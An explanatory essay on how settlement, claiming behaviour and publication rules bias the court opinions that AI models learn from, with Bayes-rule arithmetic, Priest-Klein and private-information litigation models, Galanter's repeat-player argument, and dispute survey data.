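# Selection effects in court cases and the norms learned from case law

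## How a dispute becomes a text that a model learns from

Case law is the body of written decisions in which judges explain how they resolved particular disputes. In common-law countries such as the United States and England, judges follow many of these decisions as precedent in later, similar cases, and lawyers search them to work out what the law permits. Court opinions are also part of the training data of large language models, which are AI systems that learn to produce text from huge collections of writing. Some researchers want to use case law deliberately as a source of norms for AI. A norm is a standard of conduct that people expect one another to follow, whether or not a court has ever stated it.

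Judges see very little of the conduct that norms cover. Most of it never causes a dispute, and most disputes end without a judge's decision. Anyone who learns from judicial opinions therefore faces a selection effect, which means that the cases they see differ from cases as a whole because of how those cases reach them. How much harm this does depends on who selects the cases and what the reader hopes to learn.

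### A fall on an icy pavement

Suppose a woman slips on the ice outside a hardware shop in an American city and breaks her wrist. She first decides whether to hold anyone responsible. Many people who fall on ice blame the weather or their shoes, and then there is no dispute. If she does complain, the shopkeeper will probably pass the matter to an insurance company, where a claims adjuster decides whether to pay, refuse or haggle. Many grievances end there, and the only record is a file that the insurer keeps private.

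She will usually need a lawyer to go further. American injury lawyers mostly work for a share of whatever they recover, so they weigh the likely award and the chance of winning it against the hours the case will take. A lawyer may take the case if she broke her wrist, but seldom if she only has a bruise, however careless the shopkeeper was.

The lawyer then files a complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit. It will probably go to a state court, because a federal court would take an ordinary injury claim only if the parties came from different states and had more than $75,000 at stake. The court opens a docket, its full record of the case, and a judge now has a say in whether the case continues. The shop can file a motion to dismiss. The judge then assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether the law offers any remedy for them. If the judge lets the suit continue,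 the two sides enter discovery, in which each must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. Perhaps the shop's camera shows the owner spreading salt twenty minutes before the fall. The shop may then move for summary judgment, asking the judge to decide without a trial because no real disagreement about the facts remains. Either motion can end the suit, and the ruling on it may be the only reasoned text the suit produces.

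Throughout this process the parties can settle, ending the dispute by agreement without a court's decision. In an ordinary injury suit between adults, they don't need a judge's permission. Settlement is easier when both sides predict roughly the same result in court. The best-known model of the choice between settlement and trial, published by George Priest and Benjamin Klein in 1984, is based on this idea. After a settlement, the docket will show a dismissal, but seldom who was in the right or how much was paid, and the agreement may require both sides to keep quiet.

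If the parties do not settle and no motion ends the suit, it goes to trial, and either side can usually insist on a jury. Jurors return a verdict, often by filling in a short form, and give no reasons. So a trial, though it is the fullest hearing a dispute can get, may leave less for a reader to learn from than a ruling on a motion.

Judges have a good deal of freedom over how many reasons they give. A trial judge can deny summary judgment in one line or in twenty pages. The losing side decides whether to appeal. An appeal costs money and mostly concerns errors of law, since appellate judges do not hear the witnesses again. Appellate courts must normally hear a first appeal, but a state's highest court can usually turn down a second. Courts also decide which opinions count as precedent. Lawyers call these opinions "published" and the rest "unpublished", though an unpublished opinion may still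 appear in a database. Most decisions of the federal courts of appeals are unpublished.

The last choices about which texts a model learns from are made by people with no part in the lawsuit. An archive or a commercial publisher collects opinions, and whoever assembles a training corpus, the text a model learns from, picks among the archives. In *Pile of Law*, Henderson, Krass and colleagues (2022) gathered about 256 gigabytes of English-language legal and administrative text from 35 sources, including court opinions and filings, contracts, statutes and casebooks. They used material that was already public and mostly under permissive licenses, whereas some earlier teams had trained on smaller collections that included restricted private data. They observe that each source has its own "implicit filtering mechanism", meaning its rules on privacy and offensive language. American federal courts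 keep dates of birth and account numbers out of public filings, a judge can seal a case or let a party sue under a pseudonym, and German courts remove all identifying information from their judgments. The phrase applies equally to the earlier stages, which filter out whole disputes rather than names and numbers.

### What researchers want from case law

The argument for learning norms from courts starts from the fact that developers cannot list in advance every situation an AI system will meet and the right action in each. Nay (2023), in *Law Informs Code*, points out that people who draft contracts and statutes have the same problem, and that lawyers handle it with open standards such as "reasonable" care, whose meaning judges work out case by case. A model that had learned from many such rulings might apply the standard to a situation nobody foresaw. Nay also thinks that surveys, crowd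 workers' moral judgments and AI developers' beliefs are worse sources of norms because they lack an authoritative way to combine what different people want, whereas a court's ruling settles the point and voters can press their representatives to change the law.

Nay's article gives an example from a system that converts court opinions into data for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its actions. The system breaks an opinion into steps, each with a state (the situation), an action and a "legal reward". In the example, M&T Bank sponsors a retirement plan for its employees. The bank appoints or removes members of the plan's committee, and the reward is "unsure". The bank then adds six expensive, poorly performing funds from a company it has bought, and the reward is "negative".

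The meaning of such a label depends heavily on the procedural stage. The example mentions a "putative" class of plaintiffs, which normally means one the court has not yet certified, so the ruling may well have come early, perhaps on a motion to dismiss. If so, the label records how a court would judge the facts the plaintiffs alleged. A model could still learn something from it about a bank's duties, but the label would be poor evidence of what the bank did.

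*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, January 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes three uses of law. Developers could train systems to comply with legal rules, adapt lawyers' methods of interpretation to guide how systems reason, or borrow legal structures such as the duties an agent owes a principal. Case law is mostly relevant to the first two. Kolt and colleagues value its detail, because real disputes test a rule repeatedly and the applications accumulate, while the principles that AI companies write for their models have traditionally come with few worked examples. Case law is already in the data used for pre-training, the first and broadest stage of a model's training. The survey suggests that developers could add more of it or repeat what is there.

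*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, May 2026) takes the comparison between courts and models furthest. It likens precedent to training data because judges and models both extrapolate from past patterns to new cases. The essay opens with a judge facing a new case, perhaps a slip-and-fall claim, but most such disputes end before reaching a judge. The injured woman, an adjuster and a lawyer have each already had a chance to end this one.

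Caputo also discusses a method that doesn't use court records. Researchers start with a few seed cases, experts name the features that matter (such as a user's age), a language model writes variations, and people decide each one. These invented cases avoid the selection effects of litigation, but Caputo objects that the experts' choice of features narrows the range of cases from the start.

All three works concede limits. Nay grants that law partly reflects who has held political power, that past legal data contains institutional prejudice, and that law does not address many values people hold. Kolt and colleagues call legal compliance a "lower bound" for safe and ethical AI. They add that law is often contested and sometimes unjust, and that lawmakers expected much of it to be only partly enforced, so perfect obedience could do harm. For example, a self-driving car that never broke the speed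 limit would keep to it even in a medical emergency. Caputo accepts that nobody can fully predict how a model will extrapolate from a set of cases, and describes models as "majoritarian machines" that reproduce the most common view in their data.

These concessions are real, but they mostly concern the content of law or the behavior of models. Kolt and colleagues list nine open questions, and none is about how disputes reach a judge. Caputo's remark about majorities comes closer, since the majority view in a corpus of judicial opinions may not be the majority view elsewhere. Nay prefers law to ethical theory partly because legal databases have "sufficient ecological validity", meaning that the data resemble real-life conditions. This claim is the most exposed to selection effects. It may be right about how judges apply a legal standard, but it is doubtful about how shopkeepers behave in winter.

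### The selection effect as a formula

A short piece of probability, a form of Bayes' rule, makes the worry exact. Let x stand for a kind of incident, such as "a fall on ice that had lain for three hours". Then

P(x | in corpus) = P(x) × P(in corpus | x) / P(in corpus)

The term on the left is the share of incidents in the corpus that are of kind x, which is the share a learner sees. P(x) is the share of kind x among all incidents, including those that nobody complained about. P(in corpus | x) is the chance that an incident of kind x ends up as a text in the corpus, and P(in corpus) is the same chance averaged over incidents of every kind. The ratio P(in corpus | x) / P(in corpus) is the factor by which the corpus overrepresents or underrepresents x.

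An example with invented numbers shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose that 10,000 of 100,000 falls are close cases, meaning that their facts are so near the legal line that informed people could expect either result. If one in 500 close cases and one in 10,000 clear cases produce an opinion that enters the corpus, the corpus will hold 20 close cases and 9 clear ones. Close cases would then make up 69 percent of the texts, although they are only 10 percent of the falls.

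The formula also shows that strict filtering leaves fewer texts but does not by itself bias the corpus. A legal system that decided one dispute in a million, chosen at random, would give an unbiased sample, because P(in corpus | x) would be the same for every x and would cancel. Bias arises when some kinds of case are more likely than others to pass a stage, and these differences multiply across stages. For a dispute that goes through every stage, the chance of entering the corpus is the chance that the injured person complains, times the chance that the complaint becomes a lawsuit, times the chance that the lawsuit ends in a written opinion, and so on through the corpus builder's choices, where each chance is calculated only among disputes that passed the previous stage. If serious injuries are three times as likely as minor ones to pass each of four stages, the corpus will overrepresent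 them 81-fold relative to minor ones.

The description x can include the result as well as the facts. Suppose insurers settle the claims they expect to lose and fight the rest. Then, among falls with similar recorded facts, the shopkeeper will win too many of those that reach an opinion, and a better mix of falls would not correct this.

### The rule, the base rate and the weight of reasons

Whether selection matters depends on what the learner is trying to get from the cases. One possible aim is to learn the line between conduct that makes a defendant liable and conduct that does not. For an icy pavement, that line might be how long after a snowfall the owner may leave the ice alone. Close cases are good evidence of where it falls. If courts excuse a delay of three hours but hold an owner liable for one of nine, the line is somewhere between, and a hundred opinions about owners who did nothing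 for a week would not locate it more precisely. This inference works only if the decided cases have the results that such facts would generally get.

A base rate is how common a kind of conduct or outcome is among all instances, such as how often shopkeepers salt the pavement or how often a fall is the shopkeeper's fault. Court opinions are close to useless for estimating base rates, because when a shopkeeper salts the pavement and nobody falls, no text records it. Yet a language model learns frequencies whether or not anyone wants it to, because it learns what text usually follows what. If its only training text about shopkeepers were negligence opinions, most of the shopkeepers in that text would be defendants.

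A learner may also need to infer how much weight each reason carries, such as how much it counts against the owner that he knew about the ice, or against the walker that she saw it. Opinions can help because judges give their reasons publicly, and Caputo notes that opinions report many more facts than the decision strictly needs and explain which ones mattered. But judges write mostly about what the parties contest. A consideration so strong that it ends nearly every dispute in which it appears will lead to settlements and little written discussion, so a learner that measured importance by the amount of discussion would rank it far too low.

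Nay already draws part of this division, arguing that case law is the place to learn how a general directive applies to particular facts, while statutes are better for learning about the world and what people value. In practice, a model learns from everything at once. Nay cites a result from the Pile of Law research that shows two of these kinds of learning together. American courts conventionally use the name "Jane Doe" for a woman who sues anonymously. In cases that did use a pseudonym, a model trained on the legal collection ranked "Jane Doe" about three points higher than a general-purpose model did. It also ranked the name slightly higher everywhere else. The gain in pseudonym cases remained after the researchers adjusted for this general tendency, so the model had apparently learned part of the rule for when courts allow anonymity, along with a base rate specific to court cases.

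## Economic models of which disputes settle and which are tried

Settlements bias the case law only if some kinds of dispute settle more readily than others. Economists have argued since the 1970s about which disputes fail to settle. In some models the courts see mostly close cases, while in others they see mostly cases that one side privately expected to win.

### Disputes as points on a line

Most of this literature responds to *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Priest and Klein, 1984), which places every dispute on a line. A dispute's position, y, measures the defendant's degree of fault. The decision standard, y*, is the point where liability begins. For the fall on the pavement, y could be the number of hours the shopkeeper left the ice uncleared, and y* could be six hours. Courts in the model make no mistakes, so the plaintiff wins at trial if y is at or above y* and loses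 otherwise.

Both sides know the standard, but neither knows y exactly. The plaintiff's estimate is yp = y + εp and the defendant's is yd = y + εd. The errors εp and εd are independent of each other and follow a bell curve centered on zero, with the same standard deviation σ, which is the typical size of a mistake. Each side then works out the chance that the plaintiff will win. Call the plaintiff's figure Pp and the defendant's figure Pd:

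Pp = Φ((yp − y*)/σ) and Pd = Φ((yd − y*)/σ)

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

The remaining symbols are sums of money. J is the damages the defendant will pay if he loses. A trial costs the plaintiff Cp and the defendant Cd, and settling costs them Sp and Sd. C and S are the two totals. The plaintiff will accept nothing below PpJ − Cp + Sp, which is what she expects from a trial, adjusted for costs. The defendant will pay nothing above PdJ + Cd − Sd. If her minimum is higher than his maximum, no deal can satisfy both of them and the case goes to trial. Rearranged, the condition for trial is

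Pp − Pd > (C − S)/J

So a dispute goes to trial only if the plaintiff's estimate of the probability that the plaintiff will win exceeds the defendant's estimate by more than the extra cost of a trial as a share of the damages. William Landes, Richard Posner and John Gould had developed this rule in the early 1970s, taking the two probabilities as given. Priest and Klein derived the probabilities from facts.

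Klerman and Lee, in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (2025), give an example that shows why this step matters. To apply it to the icy pavement, let σ be one hour, and suppose the walker estimates that the ice lay for six hours, exactly the legal limit, while the shopkeeper estimates five. She puts her chance of winning at 50 percent and he puts it at 16 percent. The gap of 34 points is slightly more than the value of about one third that Priest and Klein assumed for (C − S)/J, so the case goes to trial. Now suppose she estimates four hours and he estimates three. They still disagree by an hour, but she puts her chance of winning at 2.2 percent and he puts it at 0.1 percent. The gap is only 2.1 points, so the case settles.

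Suppose the damages are $90,000 and each side would pay $20,000 for a trial or $5,000 for a settlement. In the first case, the plaintiff will not take less than $30,000 and the defendant will not pay more than $29,400, so they go to court over a difference of $600. In the second case, the defendant would pay up to about $15,000, while the plaintiff's minimum is about minus $13,000, because a trial would cost her far more than she could expect to win. The model counts this as a settlement, although a real defendant might wait for her to give up. Klerman, Lee and Liu (2018), in *Litigation and Selection with Correlated Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, criticize the model for letting a plaintiff with almost no chance of winning make a believable threat to go to trial.

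Another objection is that the two sides in the model never talk to each other. If they began with the same beliefs about disputes in general and then honestly shared their estimates, they should end up agreeing, and every case would settle. Lee and Klerman (2016), in *The Priest-Klein hypotheses*, reply that the two sides may have no reason to be honest. The two sides may also know the same facts but disagree about how a court will see them, and then talking doesn't help.

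### Where fifty percent comes from

Priest and Klein are best known for predicting that plaintiffs will tend to win half of the cases that go to trial. The win rate, meaning the share of decided cases that plaintiffs win, follows from how trials cluster around the standard. Let z = (y − y*)/σ be a dispute's distance from the standard, measured in typical errors. Let f(y) be how common disputes are at position y, and t(z) the chance that a dispute at distance z goes to trial. Then

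win rate at trial = ∫₀^∞ f(y* + σz) t(z) dz ÷ ∫₋∞^∞ f(y* + σz) t(z) dz

The numerator counts trials that plaintiffs win, and the denominator counts all trials. As both sides get better at forecasting, σ shrinks and trials concentrate in a narrow band around y*. There f is nearly constant, so it cancels, leaving t(z). If both sides have the same amount at stake, t(z) is symmetric around the standard, so plaintiffs win half of the trials. This result holds whether most shopkeepers are careful or careless, and whether the law gives them two hours or ten.

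The symmetry disappears when the stakes are unequal. Suppose the defendant is a doctor whose reputation would also suffer, so that the total loss from an adverse verdict is α times the damages. The condition for trial becomes Pp − αPd > (C − S)/J. With α = 2, the estimates of 50 and 16 percent give 50 − 32 = 18 percentage points, well below the one third needed for trial, so the dispute that previously went to trial now settles. The doctor goes to trial only when very confident of winning, so plaintiffs win fewer than half of the trials.

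How strongly trials cluster around close cases also depends on the threshold, which Priest and Klein set at one third for a poor reason. They took the figure from the usual contingent fee, the share of the award that an American injury lawyer keeps. Klerman and Lee point out that a client who pays a third of the proceeds pays it whether the case settles or goes to trial, so under a simple arrangement of this kind C equals S and the threshold is zero. The fee also leaves out the defendant's costs. If the threshold were exactly zero, every case in which the plaintiff happened to be the more optimistic side would go to trial. Those cases would be a random half of all disputes, including clear ones, so the selection effect would vanish. Defendants usually save money by settling, so the true threshold is probably above zero, but the 1984 article did not measure it properly.

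The limit itself is the other weak point, because real litigants make sizable forecasting errors. Priest and Klein concluded that parties forecast almost perfectly because only about one percent of American cases reached trial, and they inferred that the other 99 percent settled. But judges end many suits on motions, and later researchers put the American settlement rate nearer two thirds, which implies larger errors. The band of tried cases is therefore wide, and the mix of underlying disputes still affects who wins.

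In this model, the tried cases are an unrepresentative sample of disputes, but each is decided correctly on its facts. Statisticians call this covariate shift. Someone learning the rule from these opinions could still find the six-hour line.

### Five hypotheses under one name

Priest and Klein supported their results with graphs and simulations rather than proofs, so later scholars often tested different claims under the same name. Klerman and Lee distinguish five such claims.

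| Hypothesis | Content | Standing in theory |
|---|---|---|
| Trial selection | The disputes that go to trial are not a random sample of all disputes. | True in the 1984 model and in nearly all later ones |
| Fifty-percent limit | With equal stakes, the plaintiff win rate at trial approaches 50 percent as both sides' errors shrink toward zero. | True in the 1984 model, and in some models where each side holds part of the information |
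| Fifty-percent bias | With equal stakes, the win rate at trial is closer to 50 percent than it would be if every dispute went to trial. | True when both sides forecast very accurately; otherwise true only for some distributions of disputes |
| Asymmetric stakes | The side with more at stake wins more than half of the trials. | True in the 1984 model as errors shrink toward zero |
| No inferences | Win rates at trial carry no information about the law or the judges. | False under plausible assumptions, in the 1984 model and in its main rivals |

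Thirty-two years after the article, Lee and Klerman proved that the trial selection, fifty-percent limit and asymmetric stakes hypotheses hold for any distribution of disputes that is continuous, bounded and everywhere positive. These mild conditions ensure that there are some disputes near the standard and that their number doesn't jump there, which allows f to cancel.

Lee and Klerman also corrected an odd assumption in Priest and Klein's model, that litigants interpret their own estimates as if every position on the line were equally common. A sensible walker who knew that nearly all shopkeepers clear their ice within an hour would doubt her own estimate of seven hours. The three hypotheses still hold when litigants make this correction.

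Most people who say that selection pushes win rates toward half seem to mean the fifty-percent bias hypothesis, which has the weakest support of the four hypotheses about trials near or away from the limit. It is also hard to check, because it compares the actual win rate with the rate that would have resulted if the settled cases had gone to court.

### When one side knows more

In the 1984 model, both sides make honest mistakes of the same typical size. From the mid-1980s, economists who used game theory replaced this assumption with private information. Bebchuk (1984), in *Litigation and Settlement under Imperfect Information*, showed how settlement can fail because one side knows something the other does not. In the basic version, the defendant knows the plaintiff's true chance of winning, but the plaintiff knows only the distribution of such chances across similar disputes. She makes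 a single take-it-or-leave-it demand. Economists call this screening because the demand sorts defendants by what they know.

Suppose a version of the model has only two kinds of defendant. Half of all shopkeepers have good camera footage, which leaves the walker a 20 percent chance of winning, and half have bad footage, which leaves her a 70 percent chance. The damages are $100,000, a trial costs each side $10,000 and settling is free. A shopkeeper with bad footage expects to lose $80,000 by going to trial, and one with good footage expects to lose $30,000. If the walker demands $30,000, everyone pays. If she demands $80,000, only the shopkeepers with bad footage pay, and she expects to gain $10,000 after costs from a trial against one of the others. She therefore demands $80,000, which brings her $45,000 on average.

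Every trial is then against a shopkeeper with good footage, and plaintiffs win 20 percent of these trials. Had every dispute gone to court, they would have won 70 percent of the ones that settled and 45 percent overall. In *Any Frequency of Plaintiff Victory at Trial Is Possible*, Shavell (1996) used a model of this type to prove that the plaintiff win rate at trial can take any value, and that the plaintiffs who settled could have had any other win rate if they had gone to trial.

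The cases that go to trial in this example aren't especially close. When the defendant's information varies continuously, Bebchuk's model has a cutoff for the plaintiff's chance of winning. All cases below the cutoff go to trial, including those the defendant is almost certain to win, and all cases above it settle.

In 1986, Jennifer Reinganum and Louis Wilde modeled bargaining in which the informed side makes the offer. The plaintiff must guess whether a low offer from the shopkeeper means that he has good footage or that he is bluffing. In equilibrium, she rejects low offers more often, which discourages shopkeepers with bad footage from imitating those with good footage. Reinganum and Wilde's cases differed in the size of the damages. In a later adaptation, cases differ in the plaintiff's chance of winning, q, and the defendant is the informed side. The probability of a trial is then 1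 − exp(−(1 − q)/K), where K is the total cost of a trial divided by the damages. If K is one half, a case that the plaintiff has a 70 percent chance of winning goes to trial 45 percent of the time, and one that she has a 20 percent chance of winning goes to trial 80 percent of the time. No cutoff separates the cases that settle from those that are tried, but cases that favor the informed side are still more likely to go to trial.

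Hylton (1993), in *Asymmetric Information and the Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, predicted that plaintiffs should win less than half of trials in fields where defendants know more, as doctors probably do in malpractice suits, and more than half where plaintiffs know more. The two kinds of model differ most when trials are rare. According to *Reconciling Asymmetric Information and Divergent Expectations Theories of Litigation*, as the share of disputes that go to trial falls, the plaintiffs' win rate should move toward 50 percent if trials come from honest disagreement, and toward 0 or 100 percent if they come from private information.

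Private information can mislead a learner more than a surplus of close cases does. If the shopkeeper's footage comes out at trial and the judge describes it, the opinion still pairs the facts with the right result. But the opinion may leave out the decisive information. Suppose the shopkeeper's only advantage is knowing how convincing his witness will be, and the opinion records only that the ice lay for seven hours. Shopkeepers with good witnesses go to trial and the others settle, so shopkeepers win more of the reported seven-hour cases than they would if all such disputes were tried. This is selection on outcome, which means that whether a case is tried depends on who would win.

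The basic private-information models make the extreme assumption, though, that one side knows everything about the merits and the other knows nothing about the particular dispute. In Klerman, Lee and Liu's example, a dismissed employee sues for discrimination. She knows more about how her supervisor treated her, and the employer knows more about how her work compared with her colleagues'. Each can also find out a good deal of what the other knows, so their overall assessments will probably be correlated.

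They therefore kept the line of facts and the two noisy estimates from the 1984 model and added explicit bargaining. Their example is a driver who hits someone in a 30-mile-an-hour zone. If she was doing 50, an error of 5 miles an hour in either direction leaves both sides sure she was speeding, and they settle. If she was doing exactly 30, she may believe it was 25 while the person she hit believes it was 35, and they go to trial. Close cases were more likely to go to trial in most of the equilibria they found.

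The prediction that plaintiffs win about fifty percent of trials held up less well. A side that makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer can settle the cases it would probably lose, so the remaining trials favor that side. A plaintiff who makes the offer will win more than half of her trials, even though only fairly close cases go to trial. A lopsided win rate therefore does not show that the individual cases were lopsided, since the evidence in each may have favored the same side only slightly.

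This model, in which the parties' knowledge overlaps but is unequal, seems closer to ordinary litigation than either of the older models, particularly after discovery has forced the parties to exchange documents. It implies that close cases are over-represented among tried cases and that the results also somewhat favor one side.

### What a win rate can still show

Gelbach (2013), in *The Reduced Form of Litigation Models and the Plaintiff's Win Rate*, a working paper whose latest version dates from 2016, found a way to describe all these models in the same terms. Each comes down to three parts: how the two sides' beliefs are distributed across disputes, the chance L that a dispute with given beliefs goes to trial, and the chance w that the plaintiff would win it. The win rate at trial is the average of w, with each dispute weighted by L:

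win rate at trial = E[w(Qd, Qp) L(Qd, Qp)] / E[L(Qd, Qp)]

Here Qd and Qp are the defendant's and the plaintiff's beliefs about the plaintiff's chance, and E means the average over all disputes.

Gelbach then proved that a generalized Priest–Klein model can reproduce any model of this form. The generalized model lets stakes and costs vary from case to case and relate in any way to the parties' errors. A reader therefore can't determine from win rates alone whether they resulted from honest disagreement or private knowledge.

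The framework also yields a simple counterexample to the fifty-percent bias hypothesis. Suppose there are 1,000 hypothetical disputes. In 550 of them both sides are sure the plaintiff will win, and in 350 both are sure she will lose. They are right each time, and they settle. In 50 disputes the plaintiff puts her chance of winning at 90 percent and the defendant puts it at 10 percent, so they go to trial. In the last 50 the plaintiff puts her chance at 10 percent and the defendant puts it at 90 percent, so they settle. Suppose also that when the two sides disagree, the plaintiff's estimate is nearer the truth, so that her true chance is 70 percent in the disputes that go to trial and 30 percent in those where both sides are pessimistic. Plaintiffs would have won 60 percent of all 1,000 disputes if every one had been tried, but they win 70 percent of the actual trials, so selection has moved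 the win rate further from 50 percent.

Even if disagreement were so rare that it sent only one dispute in 10,000 to trial, plaintiffs would still win 70 percent of the trials. Lee and Klerman's proof does not cover this example because one side is systematically the better forecaster, whereas in the 1984 model both are equally good.

Klerman and Lee (2014) argued in *Inferences from Litigated Cases* that win rates still show which way the law is moving, both in the 1984 model and in the main private-information models. Away from the limit, selection is only partial, so if courts shorten the time that a shopkeeper may leave ice alone, settlement will offset only part of the effect and plaintiffs will win a larger share of trials. Klerman and Lee found that this increase would be large enough to detect in reasonably sized samples under a wide range of plausible conditions. They had no clear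 prediction for a change in damages, which could move the win rate either way.

Gelbach thinks this is too optimistic, because a legal change also alters which disputes reach trial. Suppose 100 cases go to trial, and plaintiffs have a 60 percent chance of winning in half of them and a 30 percent chance in the other half. Plaintiffs then win 45 percent of trials. A new rule adds ten percentage points to every plaintiff's chance, and defendants facing the stronger claims now settle. The remaining plaintiffs have a 40 percent chance, so the win rate falls by five points even though the rule helped every plaintiff.

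Klerman and Lee rule this out for the 1984 model by assuming that the distribution of disputes is log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of its density never curves upward. The bell curve and many other familiar distributions have this property. Gelbach replies that Student's t distribution with 50 degrees of freedom lacks it, although its graph is almost indistinguishable from the bell curve. Nobody can inspect the true distribution of "dispute quality" to see which it resembles. The objection is fair, but log-concavity is enough to guarantee the inference, and nobody has shown that a slight departure from it would reverse the result. For the private-information models, Klerman and Lee need a stronger condition on how the law changes the mix of cases, and Gelbach's objection is stronger there.

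A win rate is therefore poor evidence of what the law requires, but a change in the rate is usable evidence if little else changed at the same time. Opinions give a language model more evidence than a count of winners would, because they also include the facts and the reasons.

Economists have found it difficult to establish that settlement distorts the sample of tried cases in every field. In *Maybe there Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (2018), Eric Helland, Klerman and Lee noticed that settlements and court awards in a set of New York cases looked remarkably alike, and they built a model without selection bias to fit them. Generalized versions of the screening, signaling and Priest–Klein models also fitted the data.

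### Litigants who play for the rule

All the models so far treat the law as fixed before the parties start to bargain, but a decision can set a precedent, which only some litigants care about.

*Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (Galanter, 1974), an essay on the limits of legal reform, centers on this difference. Galanter calls the two types of litigant "one-shotters" and "repeat players". A person injured in a car crash is usually a one-shotter, with a lot at stake in a single claim and no expectation of another. An insurance company is a repeat player. It handles many similar claims, has little at stake in any one of them, and can plan for the whole series. A one-shotter will readily give up the chance to set a favorable rule in exchange for money. A repeat player may instead pay to settle the cases likely to produce an unfavorable rule and fight the ones likely to produce a favorable one.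 Galanter expects precedent to favor repeat players over time.

The essay takes its best example from Stewart Macaulay's research on American car manufacturers and their dealers. The federal Good Faith Act let dealers sue a manufacturer that had treated them unfairly. Dealers who had lost their franchises mostly wanted money. The manufacturers wanted court rulings so that their field staff would know how far they could go, and a manufacturer could sensibly spend $40,000 worth of lawyers' time on a case it could have settled for $10,000. It could settle when the facts favored the dealer, and defend or appeal when they did not. Macaulay reported that this led to a run of decisions favorable to the manufacturers.

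Galanter used no equations, but his argument fits the earlier notation. Suppose a dealer claims $100,000, a trial costs the two sides together $30,000 more than a settlement, and both agree on the dealer's chance of winning. In the 1984 model, they would settle. Now suppose the manufacturer values a favorable precedent at $300,000 and would lose the same amount from an unfavorable one. It will insist on a trial whenever the dealer's chance is below 45 percent, provided the dealer is willing to go on. If the dealer's chance is 60 percent, the manufacturer would pay more than the full claim to avoid a trial. Trials therefore happen even though both sides agree on the odds, and the cases that reach a judge are the ones the manufacturer expects to win.

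This is selection on outcome. The manufacturer's forecast will draw on things the opinion may not mention, such as the judge's known sympathies or the quality of the dealer's lawyer, so among cases with similar recorded facts, manufacturers will win more often than they would if every dispute were tried. Where the law is unsettled, these results also help set the standard. A learner could then read every opinion correctly, locate y* exactly where the courts have put it, and still learn a rule that one side helped set by choosing which cases the courts would see. Because the precedents are the law, better statistics would not recover a truer standard behind them.

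How far this process goes is uncertain, and Galanter presented the essay as conjecture. It lists several limits. Only a small fraction of litigation involves any disagreement about what the rule is or should be. Large organizations act through employees who have their own worries. For example, an insurance adjuster may let a large claim go to trial because approving a large settlement would look bad. Judges also have their own views and work within a learned tradition, though they cannot rule on a case that nobody brings. Injury lawyers share information about what insurers have paid, which gives even settlements some value as precedent.

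The effect should also be weaker where both sides are repeat players, as when a union faces a company, because both have a stake in the precedent. If they value it equally, the stakes in the Priest–Klein model are symmetric again and higher than before, so the extra cost of a trial is a smaller share of what is in dispute. Such parties should take more of their disputes to trial, and the precedents should lean less toward either of them. The tilt that Galanter describes is most likely in fields like consumer credit, tenancy and insurance, where an organization that litigates often faces a person who rarely does.

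## Surveys, claim files and settlement records: the disputes courts never decide

The economic models start with two parties who already have a dispute to bargain over. Much of the filtering happens earlier, when people don't notice an injury or don't complain about it. Court records don't cover this stage, so researchers have telephoned households, read hospital charts and opened insurers' files. A few have also managed to compare disputes that settled with those that went to trial, which is the difference the models try to explain.

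### From an injury to a court filing

In *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1981) set out a framework for studying the early steps of a dispute, which they called naming, blaming and claiming. "Naming" is realizing that an experience has injured you. "Blaming" is holding someone else at fault and believing that something could be done about it, which turns the injury into a grievance. A woman who falls on ice and blames her shoes has named her injury but has no grievance, because she doesn't hold anyone else at fault. "Claiming" is telling the person at fault and asking for a remedy. The claim becomes a dispute if the other side rejects any part of it or stalls.

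Their example of naming is asbestosis, a lung disease. Shipyard workers who installed insulation used to take it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years on the job, and the disease became a basis for compensation only when they began to see it as a problem. Case law from before that change would have shown no sign that employers were doing anything wrong.

Felstiner and colleagues argue that most injuries go no further than these early steps, and that naming may matter more than any later decision. They did not measure this, and they explain that it is hard to measure because asking a worker about his breathing may be what makes him notice a problem.

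Miller and Sarat (1981), in *Grievances, Claims, and Disputes*, studied what happens after people blame someone else for a problem. In January 1980, interviewers telephoned 5,147 households in five federal court districts, including South Carolina and New Mexico, and asked about 33 kinds of problem over the previous three years. The study counted problems worth at least $1,000 (roughly $4,000 today) and some others judged equally serious, such as housing discrimination. About 42 percent of households reported at least one. The table shows how many of 1,000 such grievances reached each later stage.

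| Kind of grievance | Claims | Disputes | Disputes with a lawyer | Court filings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All kinds | 718 | 449 | 103 | 50 |
| Accidents and other torts | 857 | 201 | 116 | 38 |
| Discrimination | 294 | 216 | 29 | 8 |
| Problems after a divorce | 879 | 765 | 588 | 451 |

Most people with a grievance of this size complained, and 68 percent of those who made a claim got at least part of what they asked for. Many injuries may still have gone unpursued before this stage, because the survey could cover only those that people had already recognized and blamed on someone. Among the grievances it covered, the largest drop came between having a dispute and going to court.

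The differences between the rows matter more for a learner than the overall decline. A grievance after a divorce was 56 times as likely to reach a court as a grievance about discrimination. In the selection formula, P(in corpus | x) already varies by that factor before a judge has seen any case. Miller and Sarat suggest that people who felt discriminated against rarely made a claim because finding another job or home was more urgent, complaining risked a reputation as a troublemaker, and many were unsure whether the law was on their side. Accident claims seldom reached court because insurers had a routine for paying them, and only 2.6 percent of claimants failed to reach an agreement.

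The survey left out matters that need a court, such as divorce itself, and followed up only problems that had ended. One person answered for each household, and people were more willing to report wrongs done to them than wrongs they had done. Excluding car accidents, 2.8 percent of households said that someone else had injured them or damaged their property, while 0.5 percent said that anyone had accused them of doing so. *Disputing in Legal and Nonlegal Contexts*, an essay on this line of research, adds that people probably remember disputes they avoided or gave up on least well.

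*Legal Problem and Resolution Survey 2023* (Ames, Gallop and colleagues, 2024) found almost the same rate of court use in 10,324 interviews with adults in England and Wales. The interviewers asked about "everyday" problems so that people's ideas of what counts as legal would not limit their answers. Half of the adults had had at least one such problem in the previous 18 months, and 5 percent of those people had used a court or tribunal. The match with the 50 in 1,000 from 1980 is partly luck, because the newer survey set no minimum value and counted ombudsman, arbitration and mediation services as part of the court and tribunal system.

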